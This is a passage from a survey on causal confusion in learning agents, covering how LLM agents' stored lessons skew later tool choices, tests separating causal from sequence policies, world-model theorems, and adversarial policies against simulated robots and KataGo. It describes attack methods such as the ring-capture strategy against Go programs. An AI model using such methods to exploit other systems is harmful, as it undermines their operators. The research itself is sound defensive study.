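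After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse one in 11.6% of the next runs if they had a lesson written after that failure. They did so in only 0.4% if they had either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success. In all three cases, they saw the same log and the same report of the failure.

To measure the lesson's influence, Nakayashiki subtracts the change that the reported failure causes without it:

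(lesson, after failure − lesson, after success) − (irrelevant note, after failure − irrelevant note, after success)

= (11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%) = 11.2 percentage points

or +0.112 in the paper's notation. The lesson and the reported failure had to occur together. When Nakayashiki showed the failure lesson after a reported success, the models chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. None of the notes repeated the failure as a bare fact, so part of the effect may have come from the second mention of the failure and not from the advice.

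In one world, a backup tool that had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs failed once. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that after an error, the agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run. The advice was sensible, but in the next session the agent applied it to a new run and started with the other tool, which had succeeded in only 196 of 365 runs. In another world, Grok 4.7 gave worse advice, calling the historical success rate "a weak tie-break" although the log covered 180 runs of each tool. In a third, Claude Opus 5.5 described a failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

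The backup example shows that a stored lesson can mislead an agent even when the lesson is valid, because the agent may apply it in the wrong situation in a later session. Nakayashiki did not measure how often this happened, so the experiment is better evidence that lessons can distort choices than that models store false beliefs about causes.

### When switching tools is reasonable

In half the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was +0.042 in these worlds and +0.181 in the rest. The two groups contain different worlds, so this comparison isn't a direct test of the statement's effect.

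If failures are independent, one failure doesn't change the odds for the next run, and choosing the worse tool is a mistake. Without a statement that failures are independent, a failure could mean that the tool is still out of order. Suppose a tool is down 10% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its runs otherwise, for an overall success rate of 81%. Out of every 19 failures, 10 happen while the tool is down, so after one failure there is a 53% chance that it is down. If it stays down until the next run, its chance of success on that run is 0.47 × 0.9, or about 43%. Another tool with a steady success rate of 60% would then be the better choice.

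The larger effect may therefore include some reasonable caution. But the lesson added no evidence about the tools beyond the log and the reported failure. Models given an irrelevant note had the same grounds to suspect an outage, and they almost never switched. Still, the models couldn't know that the lesson contained nothing new. They were told only that the notes came from earlier runs of the task, so they could have taken the advice as a sign of wider experience.

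Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models given the resulting lesson chose it in 0.4% of next runs, compared with 0.3% for models given an irrelevant note. Return-conditioned models have the opposite weakness of copying lucky wins. Lucky successes may have had less effect here because the log contains evidence against a lesson favouring the worse tool. The instruction for failed runs may also matter, because it implies that the agent should have done something differently. Nakayashiki tested neither explanation. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one. The results rule out an average effect of 10 percentage points after a lucky success, but not all harm.

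### Changing the instruction

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instruction for writing lessons. The first added three sentences, which told the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second used a single instruction after both successes and failures, and invited the model to state when nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

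| Model | Lesson, standard instruction | Lesson, three added sentences | Lesson, single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
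| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol (each) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The first six models in the table met Nakayashiki's criteria for a clear effect. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they write lessons or how they read them. Mentioning the worse tool in a lesson doesn't seem to determine whether a model chooses it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the tool in 67% of its lessons from these failures and never chose it, while Grok 4.7 never named it but still chose it in about a tenth of runs.

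Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 also almost never obeyed the unexplained order to use the worse tool (0 and 4 of 1,024 answers, respectively). But their own lessons still misled them, so a developer who tests an agent only with planted orders could miss the problem.

Both changes helped on average, but neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. The single instruction combined two changes, and the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. More seriously, these instructions might also discourage useful lessons. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, but if a tool had really broken, a model that attributed the failure to chance would keep calling it.

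The 11.6% comes from a test in which each model read one lesson once and named a tool without running it, so it doesn't estimate how often working agents make this mistake. Working agents collect many notes and may retrieve only some of them. They may also lack a reliable log to check the notes against, and Nakayashiki didn't test whether lacking one would make them easier to mislead.

### Notes that build up over time

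Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, let agents accumulate notes for longer. They placed 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring, and left them there for 30 hours without assigned goals. The session and the island were reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes. The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared its results with those of new agents that had no notes.

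The notes generally helped. Agents with notes put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. One useful discovery was that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's notes, the average number of five-block towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on the other tasks didn't change.

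The same method exposed a harmful note. Agent 7's notes included the false belief that the command for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably and that throwing them worked better. After the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. This is the most direct evidence that an agent both stored a false causal belief and acted on it. It comes from one agent, with five one-hour runs for each version of its notes, so it shows that such harm can happen but not how common it is. It also doesn't show whether the belief began with a few unlucky attempts or with a misunderstanding of the command.

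An agent also drew a false conclusion by comparing measurements that weren't alike. It decided that the ring flew farther than other objects because its shape made it more aerodynamic, but the simulation has no aerodynamics.

The agents could also run good experiments. One noticed that a block it threw while jumping travelled unusually far, and suggested that the block had inherited the agent's speed. It then predicted that a block thrown while falling would not go as far, and a test confirmed this.

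A false note can keep an agent from running the test that would correct it. One agent had recorded as fact that it couldn't place the rock. It later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock in its attempts to reach the island's highest point. If it had trusted the note, it would have had no reason to try. This resembles the hot stove effect, in which a learner stops sampling an option after a bad result. Written notes could make the effect last longer, because an agent starting a new session can't tell how weak the original evidence was unless the note includes it. Cloos and colleagues found that agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

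### Testing a lesson before storing it

Stored lessons don't always influence agents so strongly. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that agents relied consistently on full records of past runs but often overlooked or misread condensed summaries, partly because the summaries weren't specific enough. Overlooking a false lesson could limit its damage, but an agent that misreads a sound lesson can make a bad choice, as in the backup example.

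Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that vague lessons can make agents perform worse. They had an agent write a lesson after each run and measured its performance with and without the lesson. Many lessons helped on closely related tasks but hurt on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons hurt more than specific ones on those tasks, and also interfered more with tasks the agent could already do. Errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it selected them only by whether they improved performance on the task they came from.

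Tang and colleagues therefore treat each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent must state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what effect to expect and how to check the result. It then tries the lesson temporarily on three groups of tasks: some where the lesson should help, some designed to reveal whether it is too broad, and some that the agent already solves. The agent stores the lesson only if it helps enough on the first group and does little harm on the others. If the lesson fails only in certain situations, the agent can narrow its conditions once and retest it. With this procedure, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful.

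In the two-tool experiment, such a test would let an agent discover that switching tools lowers its success rate, but the agent would need more than one trial. If the tools succeed 85% and 60% of the time and the agent tries each once, the worse tool does better 9% of the time and the two tie 57% of the time. Repeated trials require a reliable way to check the results and tasks that the agent can safely run again. An agent that books deliveries, for example, can't send the same parcel 20 times to find out whether a note is true.

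## How can one test whether a policy has learned a cause or only a sequence?

A developer can read an agent's written lesson and try it out. A trained network contains no such statement, so a tester has to judge it by its behaviour. The usual measures, return and prediction accuracy on held-out data, cannot show whether a policy has learned a cause.

A warehouse robot might learn to drive up to a sliding door, tap a touch plate on it, wait for it to open and drive through. The plate is wired to the door's motor, so the tap causes the door to open. During training, the door was nearly always shut, it took two seconds to open, and a yellow line on the floor marked where to stop. This training could produce either a causal policy or a sequence policy. The causal policy relies on the tap's effect on the door. It taps when the door is shut, drives when the door is open, and tries something else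 if tapping doesn't work. The sequence policy stops at the yellow line, taps, counts two seconds and drives.

Held-out runs come from the same warehouse, with the same line and the same two seconds, so both policies predict them equally well. The policies also get equal returns, because both robots get through the door in the same time. Held-out accuracy was just as misleading for the policies that received an expert's previous action.

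Rare exceptions hardly change a policy's average performance. Suppose a worker leaves the door open in one run out of 1,000. The sequence policy taps the air and waits, which wastes three seconds, or 0.003 seconds per run on average. A tester who looked only at runs with an open door would see the full three-second delay every time. Searching the logs for such runs takes little effort and is a sensible first step, but exceptions can have causes of their own. If the worker is still standing in the doorway, a causal policy will stop as well.

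### Five tests at the door

The alternative is to break the training associations deliberately. The table lists five ways to do this, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| What the tester does | Causal policy | Sequence policy |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the yellow line | Stops at the door and taps | Misses its cue and doesn't tap |
| Slows the motor, so the door takes six seconds to open | Waits until the door is open | Drives into the door after two seconds |
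| Opens the door before the robot arrives | Drives through without tapping | Stops, taps the air and waits |
| Disconnects the touch plate | Taps again, then tries another route | Taps once and drives into the shut door |
| Replays a recorded run with a pause in place of the tap | Sees that the door is still shut and taps | Drives into the shut door |

To test whether the policy responds to the line, the tester can run the policy with and without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the probability of a tap. This needs no changes to the door and can even use edited camera images, but it can mislead in both directions. If a sign beside the door also marks the stopping place, the policy may use either cue, and removing only the line will have no effect. If the tester hides the line behind a black rectangle, the policy may fail because it has never seen one. It is better to replace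 the line with ordinary floor and, for comparison, to edit an irrelevant patch of the same size. Even a clear result shows only that the policy uses the line, which a causal policy might also do to judge where to stop.

Slowing the door's motor changes how the world responds while leaving each camera image familiar. The ice in the Frozen T-Maze did the same for agents that relied on their usual paths. A policy that has learned only a sequence can still pass by luck. If it always waits eight seconds, it will get through a door that takes six, so the tester should try several delays. A failure is also ambiguous, because the new task may be too hard for any policy. If a policy trained with the slow door succeeds, the task is at least possible.

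The next two tests weaken the contingency between the tap and the opening. One produces the opening without a tap, which raises P(open given no tap), and the other withholds the opening after a tap, which lowers P(open given tap).

If the door is already open, a policy that drives through without tapping has passed, but it may only have a habit of driving into any gap it sees. A more demanding version opens the door two seconds after the robot arrives, whether or not it taps, so the contingency is zero, and lets the policy continue to learn. A learner that responds to contingency should gradually stop tapping, as the mice did with their disconnected lever, provided that it sometimes tries not tapping and that each tap carries some penalty. Without a penalty, continuing to tap is not a mistake. A policy that has stopped learning can't adapt to this version, so its continued tapping would not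 show whether it had learned a cause or only a sequence.

Disconnecting the plate is more revealing because the next step in the sequence now leads to a collision. But the tester has to decide what a sensible response looks like. Suppose a working plate misses 5% of taps, and 1% of plates are broken. After one failed tap, the probability that the plate is broken is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%

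After two failures it is 80%, and after three it is 99%. A causal policy should therefore tap two or three times before it gives up, and a tester who counted the second tap as blind repetition would be wrong. A separate collision-avoidance program can hide the opposite fault. If the policy orders the robot to drive at the shut door and the program stops it, the robot seems to have noticed the problem, so the tester needs to record the policy's commands as well as the robot's movements.

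To find out what one tap did on one occasion, the tester can replay the moment in a simulator with the same chance events but a pause in place of the tap, as in counterfactual credit assignment. If the door now stays shut, the tap opened it in the original run. If the door still opens, perhaps because a motion sensor operates it, the tap was useless. When the door stays shut, the tester can also let the policy continue after the pause to see whether it reacts.

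This test can miss a real cause if something else would have produced the same result. If a worker was about to open the door from the other side, it opens with or without the tap, even if the tap was what actually opened it. The result of a replay may also change if chance events turn out differently. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) addresses this in a method that looks for small changes to an agent's recent actions that would have prevented a failure. In its farming example, a plant dies and the method tries giving it more water at the start. It first checks whether the plant would have survived in the same sunny weather, then simulates other weather and calculates how often the plant survives. Gajcin and Dusparic assume that the tester can rerun the environment with its chance events fixed. In a real warehouse, an error in the tester's model of the door could lead to a wrong conclusion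 about the tap.

### An early automated version

Two years before *ACTER*, *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) automated part of this work by checking trained policies for causal confusion before deployment.

The program begins with critical states, where the policy's estimated value is at least as high as in any state it could reach next. These are usually moments just before a large reward. From each one, the program creates altered states by forcing a single feature to a new value. It keeps those that the agent has rarely seen, which the researchers defined as at most once in 100 recorded runs.

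A policy might fail in an altered world because it relies on a false association or because the task has become impossible. To tell which, the program also trains and tests versions of the policy without access to some features, using a training method much like the one de Haan and colleagues used for imitation learners. If the original policy fails and a version without some feature does much better, the program reports causal confusion. If every version fails, it reports nothing.

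In the first trial, a taxi on a five-by-five grid had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Gajcin and Dusparic added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination. To produce a confused policy, they scrambled the destination during training, so the policy had to rely on the description. The program found 16 critical states and flagged four in which the taxi was about to drop off the passenger, one for each possible destination. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

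In the other trial, a car waited behind another vehicle at a traffic light. The confused policy ignored the light and copied the vehicle in front. The program flagged one of two critical states, after an intervention in which the vehicle ahead drove through a red light. The right features depended on the situation, because the car needs to watch the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it but should ignore its movements at a red light. When the researchers retrained both policies to use the suggested features in the flagged situations, the program found no further confusion. For the traffic policy, they also had to add training runs in which the vehicle ahead sometimes ran the light.

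These results show that the program can find a fault its designers planted in worlds with five or six named features. The designers limited the search to four sets of features for the taxi and three for the car. With 20 features there would be more than a million sets, and a camera image comes with no list of features. The program followed each policy for only three steps in the taxi world and one in the traffic world, so it would miss an error whose consequences come later. People still had to inspect the flagged worlds and decide where each set of features should apply.

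### Agents that have to find the cause themselves

In all these tests, the tester chooses the interventions. Another approach is to give the agent an unfamiliar system and measure whether it can work out the causes by acting on it.

Psychologists have long run such tests with the blicket detector, a machine that switches on when certain objects are placed on it. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared adults with six language models on a version with four objects. Under one rule, any of the special objects switched the machine on, and under the other, all of them had to be on it together. Participants could test any combinations they chose and stop when they liked, and then had to name the special objects and the rule. With 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, there were 32 hypotheses.

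The "all" rule is harder because a single success gives less information. If objects A and B together switch the machine on, the cause could be A, B or the combination, and only further tests can separate these. Of the 51 adults who ran their own tests, 48 solved the "any" version completely and 34 solved the "all" version. GPT-5 scored 24 of 24 on the "any" version and 22 of 24 on the "all" version. The other models did worse on the "all" rule, and DeepSeek's chat model did worst, with one success in 24. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that language-model agents in earlier work also reliably found "any" rules but failed on "all" rules. GPT-5 is now an old model, so these results don't show the limit of what current language models can do.

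The comparison among the people is more relevant to learned policies. One group ran their own tests, and a second watched another participant's tests and results. A third proposed tests but received the results of someone else's, so an outcome followed each proposal but did not depend on it. Thinking up good tests did not help people who saw the results of different ones. Under the "all" rule, 69% of the people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers and 12% of the proposers.

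*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a much harder test of the same kind. It is a set of small visual games that come without rules or instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *Schema* (2026), the score compares how many actions the agent and first-time human players take on each level, gives more weight to later levels, and applies a quadratic penalty when the agent takes more. An agent that tries random actions until something works therefore scores poorly.

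Scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March and July figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). The September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that it needed the special setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard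 setup.

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that these two changes alone tripled an earlier model's score. Memory therefore accounts for much of the difference between the columns, which makes sense because an agent can't learn from an experiment if it has lost the result.

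With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize concludes that it built "causal world models" efficiently, as the benchmark requires. This is strong evidence that a current language model can find out what its actions do in a new environment.

Success on these games is much weaker evidence about a trained control policy such as the robot's. The agents that do well work out the rules while they play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test hypotheses with short batches of actions, then record confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files. The system has no learned exploration policy, and nobody trained its network on the test games. The robot's network holds whatever associations its training runs contained,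 and the robot doesn't run experiments at the door. Even if a language model could work out what the touch plate does in three taps, that would be no evidence about whether a different network, trained on thousands of identical runs, had learned the same thing.

Causes are also easier to learn in the games than in a warehouse. ARC Prize notes that the games' mechanics are deterministic and their goals fixed. The same action in the same full state always has the same effect, so an exact repetition would expose a coincidence. In a warehouse, the same action can have different effects because doors jam and workers open them from the other side. Still, a model with this skill could help with testing by proposing which features of the warehouse to change and running the trials in a simulator, much as *ReCCoVER* tried to do with a fixed procedure.

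### Does robust behaviour require a causal model?

A tester can try only a limited number of changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that cope with a wide range of changes to their environment. They measure performance by regret, which is how far an agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment, meaning which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If the regret is zero, the reconstruction is exact.

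The proof finds the points at which the agent's best choice switches. Suppose a robot has to pick a route before it can see a certain door. The direct route is worth 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut, and a detour is always worth 0.6. Parking a forklift on a floor mat may open the door, and the tester wants to know the probability *p* that it is open when someone does this. The tester tells the robot that someone will lock the door with probability *q*, and will otherwise park the forklift on the mat. The direct route is then worth (1 − q) × p, so the best choice switches to the detour when

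(1 − q) × p = 0.6

If the robot switches at q = 0.25, then p = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. The tester then keeps the mat empty and tells the robot that someone will prop the door open with probability *q*. If the robot switches to the direct route at q = 0.5, the door must be open with probability 0.2 when nobody interferes, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The tester has therefore learned, without looking at the door, that the forklift raises the chance that it is open by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

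A robot with a little regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If its choices can be worth up to 0.03 less than the best ones, the estimate of *p* can be off by about 0.04. Richens and Everitt show that, for small regret, such errors grow in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose well under these shifts.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The shifts have to reach every variable in the environment, including common causes that the agent can't observe. The agent receives a description of each shift, although Richens and Everitt point out that coping with unannounced shifts would be harder and so would require at least as much knowledge. The best choice has to depend on the state of the environment, and the theorem leaves out a few finely balanced cases. Most importantly here, the agent's decision must not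 affect the environment. Choosing a route past a door meets this condition, but tapping the door to open it doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the proof could be extended to decisions that do affect the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover actions that change the environment, but they vary the agent's goals and leave the environment as it is. Their agent can follow instructions made up of several steps. It sees the full state, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. If it fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent on goals with up to *n* steps, a tester can recover the probability *P* of any transition with an error of at most

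√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a tap opens the door 90% of the time and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most 0.14 for goals of up to 11 steps, and at most 0.045 for 101 steps.

A tester can estimate the success rate an agent assigns to a tap by making the agent bet on the results. For example, the agent must bet on whether 20 taps will produce at most *k* openings or more than *k*. If a tap works 90% of the time, a good agent bets on "more than *k*" for *k* up to 17 and on "at most *k*" from 18 onwards. The switch at *k* = 18 gives the tester an estimate of 18/20, or 0.9.

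Goals with a single immediate step cannot be used to test whether an agent has learned how likely its actions are to work. If the agent only has to get the door open on the next step, tapping is the best choice whether it works 90% of the time or 10%, as long as nothing else works better. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive a useful bound on any transition probability from the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for such goals. A policy may therefore do well on these goals without containing a model of what its actions do.

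Even an agent that can reach any goal may lack some causal knowledge. Suppose a green lamp above the door lights up in the same time step as the latch releases. The agent can plan perfectly if it knows that a tap produces both, even if it doesn't know whether the latch switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit releases the latch. That difference matters only when someone removes the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

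Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and don't see the full state, and requires them to master fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of goals. In simulations with 20 states, Richens and colleagues had already recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely on some goals but did well on most.

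Nayebi also proves that knowing the effect of every intervention doesn't generally settle what would have happened on a particular occasion. For example, a door might open half the time after a tap and half the time without one. In one warehouse, a tap never makes any difference. In another, a tap always reverses what the door would otherwise have done. The probabilities are the same in both, so an agent could be optimal in either without knowing which one it was in. Only a replay with the same chance events would show the difference.

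### Rules that work without causes

The contrapositive of the 2024 theorem is that a policy without an approximate causal model must do badly under some shift. The theorem doesn't identify that shift or show that the policy will encounter it. The sequence policy works as well as any other as long as the line stays on the floor and the motor takes two seconds.

The theorems therefore do not support the common inference that a policy that performs well must understand its task. They apply only to an agent that performs well across a wide range of changes or goals, and Nayebi stresses that an agent need not learn any distinction that its goals never test. A robot that passes all five tests at the door has shown that it can cope with a missing line, a slow motor and a broken plate, but it might still fail at a door that opens towards it.

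They also don't show that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a model that its training data don't determine, however strongly its rewards favour having one. Saying that a policy contains a model means only that a tester could calculate the model from the policy's choices. The network doesn't have to store the model in any recognisable form or use it to plan.

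In principle, testers could also use the proofs to reconstruct an agent's model of the door and compare it with the wiring. But this requires giving the agent many different goals or descriptions of changes. The warehouse robot's policy accepts neither, because it only takes in camera images and outputs movements, so its tester still has to disconnect the plate.

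## What does the error cost when stakes are high or an opponent is present?

The warehouse robot that taps, counts two seconds and drives does no harm until the door opens slowly. An opponent who gains from the robot's mistakes could slow the door on purpose. Where a mistake can kill someone, waiting for experience to correct the policy is also unacceptable.

### When the outcome is someone else's choice

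Suppose a card-playing policy has learned that its opponent usually folds after a large bet. With a weak hand, such a bet wins 2 chips if the opponent folds and loses 3 otherwise. In training the opponent folded 80% of the time, so a bluff earned

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 chip

on average. This policy hasn't mistaken a sequence for a cause. The opponent folds because of the bet, and a policy that bet at random would have measured the same 80%. But that figure describes the opponent's habits, which the opponent can change. If the opponent folds less than 60% of the time, bluffing loses money. Randomised trials protect a learner from confounders, but they can't guarantee that another player will respond the same way tomorrow.

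The opponent can also stage a pattern. If the policy is still learning, the opponent might fold 100 times in a row, losing 200 chips, and then call a bluff worth 500. If the policy has stopped learning, the opponent can look for a fixed response to exploit.

### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such weaknesses in simulated sports between two robots, including sumo wrestling, penalty kicks and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Other researchers had trained the players by self-play against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one policy, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. A frozen victim behaves like part of the environment, so the attacker could use ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker had no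 access to the inside of the victim's network and could influence the victim's observations only by moving its own body.

In the runner-and-blocker game, the new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact between them. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's movements by showing the runner a fixed, typical starting pose instead:

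| What the runner sees | Games lost to an ordinary blocker | Games lost to the new blocker |
|---|---|---|
| The blocker's actual pose | 47% | 86% |
| A fixed starting pose | 78% | 1% |

The runner did much better against the new blocker when it couldn't see it, although it did worse against an ordinary one.

The wrestling results were less consistent. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls over, so the attacker couldn't lie down, and it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attackers won 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

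Replacing the blocker's pose intervenes on one input and shows that seeing the blocker made the runner fall. It doesn't establish causal confusion, because a runner does need to know where an ordinary blocker is.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls either. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved randomly or not at all. The random opponent caused almost as unusual activity in the victim's network as the attacker did. Yet neither opponent won 1% of games in sumo or the runner-and-blocker game, though they won up to half in penalty kicks. Most victims could therefore cope with strange opponents, but not with the particular poses the attacker had found.

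Gleave and colleagues suggest that the runner may use features that help against ordinary blockers but are easy to manipulate. For example, it might have learned to lean whenever a blocker's arm reaches a position that usually comes just before a shove. An attacker could then trigger the lean by moving its arm there without shoving. But the runner might instead move poorly because it has never seen the attacker's poses. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to change one part of the attacker's pose at a time and compare the runner's reactions with those it learned in training.

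Further training cut the win rate of the attacker that the runner had already met from 87% to about 10%. A second attacker, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had before that training. But it had to physically trip the runner, so the extra training may have removed some of the original weakness.

A wider range of training opponents also gives partial protection. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy trained as a single player with methods that train two players together, some of which use a population of opponents. The two-player methods mostly produced policies that were harder to exploit. Still, every finished policy eventually lost more than half its games to a new opponent trained against it.

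### Why a ring of stones fools Go programs

The simulated athletes weren't especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have reflected poor play in general. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling the last one.

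In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source program. Amateurs can beat the attacker. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring, which KataGo has wrongly judged to be safe. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo in the same way without a computer's help.

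David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*. The network may count a group's liberties by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbours. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the network can count the same liberties again as the totals go round. Wu estimated that large rings that matter occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the shortcut would have given the right answer in nearly all of KataGo's training.

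Wu also described a test of this idea. If someone edits the position to break the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappears. The test is better evidence of the cause than the attacker's win rate, because it changes the suspected feature and keeps the rest of the position as similar as possible.

Part of the explanation was that each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between nearby points. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An attacker using a ring still beat it in 78% of games. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the shortage of rings in self-play still could be.

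Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer estimated that the exact version of this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The same shape of stones is fairly common in real games, where it is usually harmless. In the critical positions, the rule decided who would win, but the network's predictions didn't change when the rule did.

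This case resembles policy confounding more closely than the runner's falls do. KataGo's network receives information about the repetition rule, just as the T-Maze agents received the signal, but its usual games almost never require that information in this form.

### Defences for Go programs

Tseng and colleagues tried three defences. They first tested networks from KataGo's developers, who had already begun to start a small share of training games from positions with rings. The second defence put an older KataGo network through nine rounds in which it learned to beat an attacker and a new attacker learned to beat it. The third was the vision transformer.

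The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each program. "Visits" measure how much the program searches before a move, and KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

| Program | Type of attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
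| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search sometimes helped a great deal. But the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked. Programs learned to beat any particular attacker fairly easily, but then lost to a ring with a different size, position or interior. These variations look minor to a person and are no harder for a person to defend against.

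A later defence, described by Ju, Wu and colleagues in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games from the original attack, this reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is useful, but resistance to an old attack is weak evidence of resistance to a new one. KataGo switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. They are stronger than its earlier networks, but given Tseng and colleagues' result, there is no reason to assume that the change alone removes the weakness.

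The champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people could now beat the best programs by playing chaotic, seemingly foolish moves, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke didn't specify the program version or its settings, so this doesn't show whether the newest networks are vulnerable. Humans can also win without such moves. In July, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, which is ordinary good play.

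### Planted experience

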